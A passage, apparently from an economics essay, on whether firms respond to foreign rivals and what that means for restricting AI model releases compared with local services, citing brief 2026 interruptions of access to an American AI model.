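That inference is uncertain, partly because the estimate for foreign rivals was imprecise and a modest response could have gone undetected. The foreign firms were all in the euro area, and a European manufacturer may react quite differently to news about American or Chinese firms. The experiment also measured what managers planned to do after hearing a statistic. A manager can ignore a foreign competitor until customers leave, so a weak response doesn't show that the competitor is harmless.

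AI model companies seem to watch foreign rivals more closely than local services do, as OpenAI's price cuts just after the release of Kimi K3 suggest. Limits on model releases therefore carry more competitive risk than limits on taxis, therapists or classrooms, which mostly serve people nearby. Limits on taxis still carry some long-term risk, because a driverless-car company that gains years of practice abroad could later arrive with a better product.

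The American interruptions of 2026 were too short to show whether a long delay would drive customers to foreign suppliers. Customers who lost Fable for 19 days could switch to another American model, and few American businesses were using Chinese open-weight models that summer. A delay of a year or more would give customers time to rebuild their software around a foreign supplier, and they might not come back. After the interruptions, some European lawmakers called Washington's power to shut off access a "kill switch" and wanted Europe to have its own AI.
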